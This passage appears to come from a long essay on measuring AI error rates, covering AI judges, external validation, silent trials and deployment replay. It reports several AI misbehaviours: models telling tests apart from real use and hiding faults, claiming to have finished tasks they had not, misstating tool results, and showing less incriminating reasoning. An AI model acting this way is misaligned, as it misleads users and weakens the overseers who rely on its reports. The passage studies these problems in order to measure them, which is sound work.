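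Koenecke and colleagues don't describe any blinding. A lack of blinding probably had little effect on the clearest cases, such as the added sentence about a blood-soaked stroller, but it could matter more in the comparison with other services, where the researchers had to decide whether an error was "comparable" to Whisper's fabrications.

### Results that nobody counts

Doctors can test a breast lump by drawing out cells with a fine needle, but sometimes the cells look suspect without being clearly cancerous. Suppose 100 women with breast cancer have this test, and 80 results are positive, five negative and 15 suspect. Sensitivity is 80 of 85, or 94%, if researchers leave out the suspect results, and 80% if they count them as missed cancers. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* recommends giving suspect results their own row in the table. It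 combines this with Begg and Greenes's correction, because only some of the women had their tissue examined.

AI systems produce unusable results too. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent failed to respond in 121 of the 381 conversations in one test set. An error rate calculated only from the other 260 would leave out nearly a third of the conversations, including some of the worst failures from a customer's point of view.

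Evaluators also drop test items because the answer key is faulty. Radford and colleagues used 16 of the 30 podcast episodes in one benchmark because the other transcripts didn't match large parts of the audio, mostly where the hosts introduced sponsors. That is a good reason, and they list the episodes they kept. They also list the 25 recordings they used to compare Whisper with professional transcribers, but don't explain why they left out the other 21 in that collection. If evaluators report how many results they excluded and why, readers can recalculate the error rate with the excluded cases counted as failures.

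### AI models as judges

Checking outputs by hand is slow, so many evaluators use a language model, which they call a judge, to classify each output as acceptable or not. A judge misses some errors and flags some acceptable outputs, so it has both a sensitivity (the share of real errors it flags) and a specificity (the share of acceptable outputs it does not flag).

Rogan and Gladen had studied the same problem in screening for disease. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), they showed that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have the disease. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies their reasoning to AI judges. The outputs that a judge flags are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

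flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives Rogan and Gladen's formula:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that a judge flags 5% of transcripts as containing fabrications, and that its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 97%. The true rate is then

(0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77 ≈ 2.6%

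In 1,000 transcripts, about 26 would contain fabrications. The judge would flag 21 of these along with 29 of the other 974, so more than half of its flags would be false alarms.

When errors are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. In this example, the corrected rate would be zero at a specificity of 95% and 5.1% at 99%. Evaluators estimate specificity by having people label some of the outputs that the judge has rated. With 200 transcripts that people had found to be free of fabrications, a specificity of 97% would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, which is too wide for evaluators to tell a true rate of zero from one of 5%.

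Many evaluators report only how often a judge agrees with people, and that figure can't replace sensitivity and specificity in the formula. If 2.6% of transcripts contain fabrications, a judge that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human checker 97.4% of the time.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested the formula on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and measured its error rates on a random tenth of the comparisons. The correction brought the estimated win rates of all six chatbots closer to those based on human votes. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

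An evaluator with a limited number of human labels can use them to correct a judge or can skip the judge and estimate the error rate from the labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out which gives the more precise estimate. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity both equal q, and there are many labels and unlimited outputs for the judge to rate, correcting the judge is better when the true rate lies within

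1/2 ± √(1/2 − 1/(4(2q − 1)²))

q has to be at least about 85% when the true rate is 50%, and nearly 98% when it is 2.6%. A judge therefore needs to be almost perfect to improve an estimate of how often a rare fabrication occurs, although a weaker one can still help people find examples. Lee and colleagues measured seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to improve on using human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

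A correction can even make a comparison between two systems worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects. In biology, the model Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

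| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks without correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with the same judge error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate judge error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The judge was much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is zero for guessing and one for a perfect judge, was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. The formula divides by this number, so at 0.09 any error in the other figures becomes about eleven times larger. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes a judge that does better than guessing, and this judge barely did on Gemma 3's answers.

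The judge's accuracy depended on which system's answers it was marking, much as a medical test's accuracy depends on the mix of patients. Anyone comparing two speech recognisers should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately on each one's transcripts. Fiedler also asks evaluators to publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and to make weaker claims when these rates are poor.

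If an automated check flags nothing, its results can't be corrected to estimate the true error rate. Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering agent that had an AI judge and an automatic pass-or-fail check. The pass-or-fail check failed none of 100 test conversations, while a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects. When the flagged rate is zero, Rogan and Gladen's formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate is.

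The judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But the pass-or-fail check did not use the judge's notes or scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. An evaluation of the judge alone would have missed this fault. The test conversations included an unusually large share of difficult orders, so the number of defects is a poor guide to how often real customers met them.

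### When nobody can establish the truth

Begg and Greenes's correction and Rogan and Gladen's formula both require some cases in which the truth is known. Nabla, the medical transcription company, erased its recordings, so nobody can obtain such cases from them. A reviewer could still compare a doctor's note with its transcript, but would miss any symptom that Whisper had invented and the note had repeated. The only remedy is to check a sample of transcripts against the audio before deleting it.

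Experts sometimes disagree even when all the evidence is available. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees independently reviewed about 10% of the submissions. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. An AI reviewer's agreement with one committee would therefore be a poor measure of its quality. Kim and colleagues instead had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms, judging separately whether each was correct, important and supported by evidence. These narrower questions should leave less room for disagreement, though the answers are still matters of judgement.

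Evaluators can also publish the disagreement itself. Zhang and colleagues had two people look for defects in 80 of the ordering agent's conversations without seeing the AI judge's scores. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, and they had eight of these in common. They agreed on 72 of the 80, or 90%, but two people who flagged conversations at random at those rates would agree on 74.2%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore

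(0.900 − 0.742) / (1 − 0.742) ≈ 0.61

where one means perfect agreement and zero means no more than chance. The defect rate is 10% if both people have to agree and 20% if one is enough, and a reader can use both figures.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one person had missed. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. If the two overlooked defects independently, the expected total is 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 conversations, only one more than they found between them. The total would be higher if some defects are hard for anyone to spot.

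## What testing on other datasets does and does not show

Even a carefully checked test shows only how a system did on the cases in it. The usual remedy is to test the finished system on data from a source that was not used to build it, which medical researchers call external validation. OpenAI did a good deal of this for Whisper but did not publish a fabrication rate.

### From held-out data to new uses

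New test data can differ from the training data a little or a lot. For a speech recogniser trained on one collection of audiobooks, the main grades are:

| Test data | Example | What a good result makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the same source | Other readers in the same collection | The system memorised its training recordings |
| Same source, later | Books added to the collection two years on | The system relies on something that has since changed |
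| Another site | Another publisher's audiobooks | The system relies on one publisher's equipment or habits |
| Another population or use | Conversations between doctors and patients | The system works only for fluent readers in quiet rooms |

Held-out data is the weakest of these tests because it shares the quirks of the training data. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, give an extreme example. Using a public collection of children's chest X-rays, they trained a program to recognise pneumonia only from the properties of each image file, such as its dimensions, size and compression settings. On held-out parts of the training images, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 99.2%. On the collection's separate test images it was 49.6%, no better than guessing. A researcher who pooled all the images and split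 them at random could therefore report excellent accuracy for a system that never used the X-ray pictures.

Testing at another hospital removes some of these shortcuts. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of model on each of four large X-ray collections and tested them on all four. The models performed substantially worse on collections they hadn't trained on. Another model could tell which collection an X-ray came from almost perfectly, so traces left by equipment and image processing are one likely reason for the drop.

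A model's accuracy can drop even between hospitals in the same country. *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* describes a pneumonia model that was accurate at the US centre where researchers built it but did poorly at another US institution.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes medical records software, built a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from their record, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic developed the model on records from three health systems and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

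In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where its AUC was only 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises their results as a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. For every 100 patients with sepsis, the model therefore flagged 33, missed 67 and raised about 240 false alarms.

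The Michigan figure isn't the model's true accuracy either. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUC in external tests of this model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. A hospital that had read only one of these studies could have formed very different expectations of the model, depending on which one it read.

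Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, a clear improvement. But accuracy still varied widely between institutions, and the positive predictive value was low, so most alerts were likely to be false. The study advises every hospital that installs the model to test it on its own patients.

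Some of the variation between hospitals can come from the reference standard. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* reports AUCs of 0.80 and 0.70 for the same model at two Dutch hospitals. The hospitals had different patients, but their data also used different official definitions of sepsis. At the first hospital, the model was fairly good at telling which patients were at higher risk, but sepsis was about 1.4 times as common as it predicted.

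Van Calster and colleagues titled a 2023 paper *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Patients differ between places, hospitals measure the same things in different ways, and both change over time. One successful external test therefore can't show how well a model will do at another hospital, or at the same one five years later. The developer of an AI system may also change the model, as OpenAI seems to have done with Whisper in November 2023.

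### Effective robustness and Whisper's claim

A more accurate system usually does better on new data too, so a good result there doesn't necessarily mean that the system copes unusually well with change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to separate the two. Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of a model f on a reference benchmark and acc₂(f) its accuracy on new data. From the results of many ordinary models, they estimate a function β that gives the accuracy to expect on the new data for any accuracy on the benchmark. The model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

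ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

In their example, model A scores 80% on the benchmark and 75% on new data, and model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on the new data, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with five for A. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) fitted the line β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2% to its image classifiers. If ordinary models follow this line, the expected accuracy on the new data is 68.6% for A and 79.7% for B. Effective robustness, ρ, is the actual accuracy minus the expected accuracy, so it is +6.4 points for A and −3.7 points for B.

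A model with high effective robustness can still be less accurate than one without special training. Taori and colleagues tested some models that were trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images. On frames from one set of videos, these models did 6.7 points better on average than expected from their benchmark accuracy. But those with one common design were 8.5 points less accurate on the frames than models of the same design without the training. Taori and colleagues therefore ask for a model's accuracy to be compared both with what is expected from its benchmark accuracy and with the accuracy of the same design without the special training.

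Radford and colleagues used effective robustness to support their claim for Whisper, with LibriSpeech as the reference benchmark. They didn't need to estimate β for their main comparison, because they chose a version of wav2vec 2.0 with the same LibriSpeech word error rate (WER) as Whisper, 2.7%. Whisper's average WER on the other 13 test sets was 12.8%, which is 16.5 points lower than that model's, and this difference is an estimate of Whisper's effective robustness.

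The size of that advantage depends on the comparison model. Radford and colleagues also tested a version of wav2vec 2.0 designed for robustness, which had a WER of 2.6% on LibriSpeech and averaged 23.7% on the other 13 sets. Whisper's advantage over this model is 10.9 points, which is still large but smaller than the 16.5 points in the earlier comparison.

Nvidia's large Conformer-CTC model did about as well as Whisper in the same results, averaging 12.0% on the 13 sets. However, it had learned from a mixture of speech datasets that may have included some of the 13. The comparison between two systems is hard to interpret when a dataset that is external for one may be part of the other's training data. Whisper may also have learned from some of the test recordings, because its training data came from the web. Radford and colleagues removed matching transcripts from that data for the set of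 TED talks, which they thought was most at risk of overlap.

### Rankings

Image classification provides the best evidence that benchmarks predict something useful. For their rebuilt ImageNet evaluation set, Recht and colleagues took photos from the same photo-sharing website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original instructions for checking them. Some of the results on the 10,000 new images were:

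| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The models kept almost the same order. The two that swapped places at the top were 0.4 points apart, which is too small a lead to predict anything.

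Overfitting to the particular images in the old test set probably explains little of the drop. Researchers had worried that a decade of tuning had caused such overfitting, which should have made newer models gain less on the new images than on the old ones. But each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

Taori and colleagues extended the comparison to 204 models. Across four new datasets, ImageNet accuracy explained between 83% and 100% of the variation in the accuracy of ordinary models. It was a much weaker predictor on a dataset that other researchers had built only from photos that one model got wrong. Models weaker than that one scored close to chance, and accuracy rose steeply among stronger models.

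These ordinary models had all trained on the same images, which seems to matter a great deal. Most of the notable exceptions among the more accurate models had trained on far more data. In speech recognition, differences in training reversed the ranking. One version of wav2vec 2.0 beat Whisper on LibriSpeech, with a word error rate of 1.8% against 2.7%, but it averaged 23.0% on the other 13 sets, nearly double Whisper's rate. Even the smallest Whisper model, which did much worse on LibriSpeech, roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained models on the other sets. A benchmark ranking is therefore most trustworthy among systems with similar training.

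Today's leading language models come from competing companies that train them differently, so we have less reason to expect their rankings to be stable. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one index and also gives models tasks from its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks from the October 2026 round, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which had similar index scores, both averaged 65% on these tasks.

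A month later, the index was a poor guide to performance on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two successors, which had roughly tied at the top of the index. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and neither model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. But with as few as 11 tasks, a gap of that size could come from just two tasks on which one model scored near zero and the other near full marks.

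Other tests of professional work can rank a different model first. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks, in fields such as chip design, law and finance, but found it weak at software engineering. An overall score can hide such differences. In Lee's earlier comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software part. A company that wants a programming assistant should use the software score instead of the total.

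A large lead on a benchmark is therefore reasonable evidence that a system will also do better on similar tasks, especially if the systems compared had similar training. A small lead, or one on an average of many different tasks, is weak evidence about which system will do better at a particular job.

### Error rates

Benchmarks are much worse at predicting how often a system will err. In the experiment by Recht and colleagues, the best original model made over 60% more mistakes on the new images. Chance can't explain this, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is at most about one percentage point. When the researchers kept only the easiest of the images they had collected, the models did almost exactly as well as they had on the original set. Small differences in how people selected correct, clear images apparently changed the error rate by about ten percentage points.

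*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models in real-world clinical applications* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) compared AI systems with clinicians in 171 studies covering 209,772 patients. All the systems had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use.

| Where the study took place | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same country or city as development | 82.9% | 77.3% |
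| Elsewhere | 74.1% | 76.3% |

On their own datasets, the AI systems have a statistically clear lead over clinicians, but their deficit on other datasets could easily be due to chance. If AI and clinicians were equally accurate, a difference at least that large would arise nearly half the time. Clinicians did about equally well in both groups of studies, which suggests that the cases in the other datasets weren't much harder, at least for people.

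The studies in the two rows tested different AI systems on different diseases, so the 8.8-point difference between the two AI figures doesn't measure how much accuracy drops when a system is used in a new place. Chen and colleagues counted a study as close to home if it took place in the same country, so some of those results may come from hospitals that had no part in development. They also left out 339 of the 510 studies that otherwise qualified, because these lacked details about patients or performance. The comparison is a reason to expect that accuracy will generally be lower in a new place, but it can't show how much to adjust the figure for a particular product.

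A system can also separate sick from healthy patients well and still have an unacceptable error rate, because its errors depend on the threshold chosen for a positive result. One of the image models that Vangala and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.974 on the separate test X-rays. But at the threshold they had set using held-out training images, its specificity on the test X-rays was only about 63%, so it would have flagged about 37 of every 100 children without pneumonia. A hospital that adopted the model with that threshold would have had far more false alarms than it might expect from the AUC.

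Accuracy fell most when people used the models. In a trial by Bean and colleagues, people consulted a language model to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. The models alone, given complete descriptions written by doctors, identified 95% of the conditions. People who used the models identified 34%, no better than people without one. The share of correct decisions about what to do, such as staying at home or going to hospital, fell from 56% to 44%.

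Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to divide the first of these falls into steps:

| What the test measures | Conditions identified |
|---|---|
| The model's answer to a complete description by doctors | 95% |
| The model's answer to a single message from a patient | 83% |
| The model's answer in a conversation with a patient | 64% |
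| The person's own answer after using the model | 34% |

Better benchmarks could capture the 31-point fall from the first two steps by using patients' own words and whole conversations. The last 30 points were lost in the interaction between the model and the person using it, so no test of the model alone can measure that loss. The size of each drop depends on the order in which Raman and colleagues made the changes, and they warn that the numbers may not apply in other settings.

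A benchmark error rate therefore measures one system on one dataset. Someone who needs the rate for another setting has to measure it there. If the system advises people, the test has to include those people.

### Kinds of error

Testing on new datasets can reveal a new kind of error only if the data contains the inputs that cause it and the error affects the score. Whisper's 13 other test sets came from outside sources, but their makers had also curated them. They consist mostly of short clips cut to match a human transcript, so each clip contains speech.

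If no dataset contains clips without speech, Whisper's error rate on such clips does not affect the average, whether there are 13 datasets or 1,300. Whisper could therefore pass the whole robustness test without being tested for this fault.

The seven sets of long recordings offered a better chance to catch invented text, because conversations and interviews that last minutes or hours contain real pauses. But curation affected these too. For 11 full-length TED talks, Radford and colleagues cut the audio before the first transcribed words and after the last, where there may be applause, music or silence. They also scored the long recordings by WER, so an invented sentence in a pause would not have stood out in the average.

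OpenAI's noise test never presented noise alone, and its artificial noise may also not represent difficult real recordings well. Taori and colleagues found that image models' resistance to artificial blurring, noise and similar changes was at best a weak predictor of how well they performed on new real photographs. Speech models may differ, but developers should test on recordings from real rooms before claiming that a model is robust there.

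External datasets can share mistakes in their answer keys as well as gaps in their inputs. Two of the X-ray collections that Rafferty and Rajan used come from hospitals on opposite sides of the United States, but the same program labelled both by searching doctors' reports. In one example, the program recorded pneumonia because the word appeared in a report that found no sign of it. A model that learned such mistakes at the first hospital could be marked correct for repeating them at the second. Two radiologists who reviewed a sample of images from these collections disagreed with a significant number of the labels.

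A new dataset may also fail to reveal a current language model's faults because it looks like a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish between test settings and real use more often, so a fault could stay hidden through any number of external tests and appear only in real use.

Whisper's fault was much easier to trigger. Researchers later measured it using UrbanSound8K and ESC-50, collections of city noises and environmental sounds that had been public for years before OpenAI released the model. These were not speech recognition benchmarks, so they were not an obvious choice for a developer who wanted to show that Whisper recognised speech.

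## Measuring errors on real use before and after release

An evaluator who samples recordings from actual use doesn't have to guess in advance which sounds will cause trouble. The sample will contain silence, traffic and people talking over each other in roughly the proportions that users meet them. Developers can sample real use in several ways, before or after release:

| Method | What goes in | What it measures | Where it fails |
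|---|---|---|---|
| Random or consecutive sampling | A random share of real cases, or every case in a period | The current field error rate | Somebody has to be using the system already |
| Silent trial | Live cases, with the output hidden from users | A new system's error rate before anyone relies on it | It can't show how people respond to the output |
| Traffic replay | Stored inputs from an earlier system | A forecast of a new model's error rate | Future inputs may differ from past ones |
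| Staged release | Use by a small group before everyone else | Errors and what users do about them | Early users may be unusual, and errors can already do harm |
| Audit after release | Regular samples of current use | Changes in the field error rate | Errors have already reached users |

### Sampling and checking real cases

Evaluators can check a random sample of cases or a consecutive sample, which includes every case that arrives until there are enough. Both methods prevent evaluators from skipping awkward cases, but consecutive cases from one clinic in one week may share a microphone, a few doctors and a flu outbreak. A random sample spread over several months avoids much of this overlap.

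Random sampling is expensive when errors are rare, because people spend most of their time checking correct outputs. An evaluator can reduce the cost by checking more of the risky cases and then correcting for having done so. Suppose that a hospital makes 10,000 recordings a month, of which 1,000 contain long silences. Reviewers check 200 of those 1,000 and find fabrications in 60, or 30%. They also check 200 of the other 9,000 and find fabrications in four, or 2%. The field error rate is then

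0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%

Dividing the 64 fabrications by the 400 recordings would give 16%, more than three times the corrected rate. The correction works only if the reviewers choose recordings at random within each group and know each group's size.

Consent can still distort the sample, because patients who refuse to let a hospital keep their recordings may have different conversations from those who agree. Weighting by length of silence would not correct for that.

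### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a new system processes live cases but nobody acts on its output. This protects patients and makes the results easier to interpret. If a visible sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never become seriously ill, and the correct alert will look like a false alarm.

In 2022, Kwong and colleagues described a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. In earlier testing, its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.90. When the researchers ran it on new patients as they arrived, without showing the predictions to the doctors, the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

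They traced the failure to changes in the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent datasets. The old test data could not have revealed the problem because it predated the changes.

A hospital could test a speech recogniser in the same way. For a month, the software would transcribe consultations while doctors wrote their notes as usual, and reviewers would check a random sample of transcripts against the audio. This would give a fabrication rate for that hospital. Measuring how many invented sentences busy doctors catch when editing transcripts would require a trial in which they see the output.

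### Replaying past traffic

A company that already runs a popular service can test a new model on what its users typed into the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each conversation off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the pre-release forecast.

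They used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, some of the rates per 100,000 replies were:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstated or invented results from a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presented uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
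| Claimed to have finished a task but had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Used the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method correctly forecast that false reports about tools would triple. But it suggested that fabricated facts would fall by half from GPT-5.2's level, and they rose by a fifth. The forecast was closer than an assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and a statistical test specified in advance found no overall advantage. Replay did better on large changes, beating the assumption of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

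Replay also beat OpenAI's older tests, which use conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. Over three releases there were 13 large changes in the rate of forbidden content, such as hate speech. Replay predicted the direction of 12 correctly, and the older tests predicted the direction of seven correctly.

Williams and colleagues registered a first set of these forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved the method and registered new forecasts the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made replay look better than it was. They corrected the mistake and published both versions of the result.

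To find out why some forecasts were wrong, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the replay setup. The setup accounted for most of the largest errors. Changes in what people asked mattered less, and on their own would have put forecasts off by a factor of no more than about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a test setup more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

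Replaying finished recordings through a new speech recognition model should be simpler than replaying chats through a new chat model. A recording is the same whichever model transcribes it, but a chat message often responds to the old model's last reply, and the new model might have replied differently. Establishing the reference standard is harder than the replay, because somebody still has to listen to a sample of the audio.

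The fabricated-facts category is also much narrower than its name suggests. The grader counts a reply only if the model presents something as true after indicating in its written reasoning that it isn't. An invented court case doesn't count if the model gives no sign of doubt, so the measure depends on how much the model reveals in its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a testing and safety report on a later model, reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The measured rate could therefore fall even if a model fabricates just as often.

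### The error rates that AI companies publish

OpenAI has also published broader rates of factual error. According to the news site Aigazine, the system card for GPT-5.2 compares three models on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with access to the web looked for mistakes:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
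| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

This is much closer to a field error rate than anything OpenAI published for Whisper. The two columns also show how much the denominator matters. The rate per response, which is the one a person who asks a single question needs, is six to seven times the rate per claim.

Aigazine describes the improvement in GPT-5.2 as 30 to 40%. The share of responses containing errors fell 34% from GPT-5.1 but only 21% from GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5.

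At rates this low, many of the reported errors could be the grader's false alarms, so the rates per claim are hard to interpret without knowing the grader's specificity.

The definition of an error matters even more. GPT-5.2 made at least one major error in 5.8% of responses by this measure, but Williams and colleagues found fabricated facts in only 0.27% of its replies. The samples of conversations differ, but most of the roughly twentyfold gap probably arises because the first figure includes all major errors and the second includes only those evident from the model's reasoning.

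In its more recent system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested factual accuracy on a different kind of sample, conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use and warns readers not to treat them as production rates. It reports how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged.

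Flagged conversations are useful for checking whether a known fault has gone away, but they favour new models. thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, that the test consists of cases where earlier models had already failed. Koenecke and colleagues had the same problem when they reran the 187 segments on which Whisper had invented text. Flags also miss any fabrication that the user believed.

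Other published figures give only the size of an improvement. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a collection of company claims, records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer on flagged conversations.

OpenAI did give an absolute rate when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the number had changed twice by the next day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first version, 2% a few hours later and 4.2% again by the next day. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra therefore appeared to hallucinate about a fifth as often as Sol in the second version, and about a third as often in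 the other two.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the run. That variation is nearly as large as the 4.2% rate itself. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told her that the system card gives barely any details of this test, not even the number of items. According to the announcement, scores were the highest achieved at any level of reasoning effort, so a user with ordinary settings might get a different rate.

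Anthropic reports several kinds of fabrication separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes one set of tests for false statements about facts and another for false statements about the input. The model did better than any other Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. These results are good evidence for ranking the models, but questions designed to provoke a fault don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

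A test with "production" in its name may not reflect ordinary use either. OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks from real conversations, but it explains in the card for GPT-5.4 that it deliberately chose difficult ones.

### Staged release and audits

A company can release a new model to a small group first and check a sample of the results before everyone else gets it. The comparison with the old model is most reliable if the company picks the group at random and checks results from both models in the same weeks. Volunteers tend to be more experienced than other users, and employees even more so.

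Before introducing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks through the model. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then started the rollout with its own staff and limited the model's use as a coding agent for an initial period. It cautions that the replay result is a better guide to the risks inside the company than outside it, because employees and customers use the model differently.

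Even a good estimate at release goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical behaviour they tracked varied more over the life of a single model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the instructions that ChatGPT receives. A field error rate therefore needs a measurement date, and a company that publishes such a rate should repeat the measurement.

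Searching for failures is different from measuring how often they occur. OpenAI has AI judges search past conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse, then checks whether the model did anything wrong. Conversations with these signs are about twice as likely to contain a breach of the company's rules for its models, so this method finds new problems efficiently. It would be a poor way to count fabrications, because a user who believes an invented fact has no reason to be upset.

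Monitoring data on self-driving cars can mislead people who treat it as a measurement. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines two American reporting schemes. California collected reports of how often self-driving systems disengaged during road tests, but companies tested on different roads and in different conditions. A national scheme collects crash reports, but several reports may describe the same crash, and a company whose cars drive more miles will have more crashes to report even if its cars are just as safe per mile.

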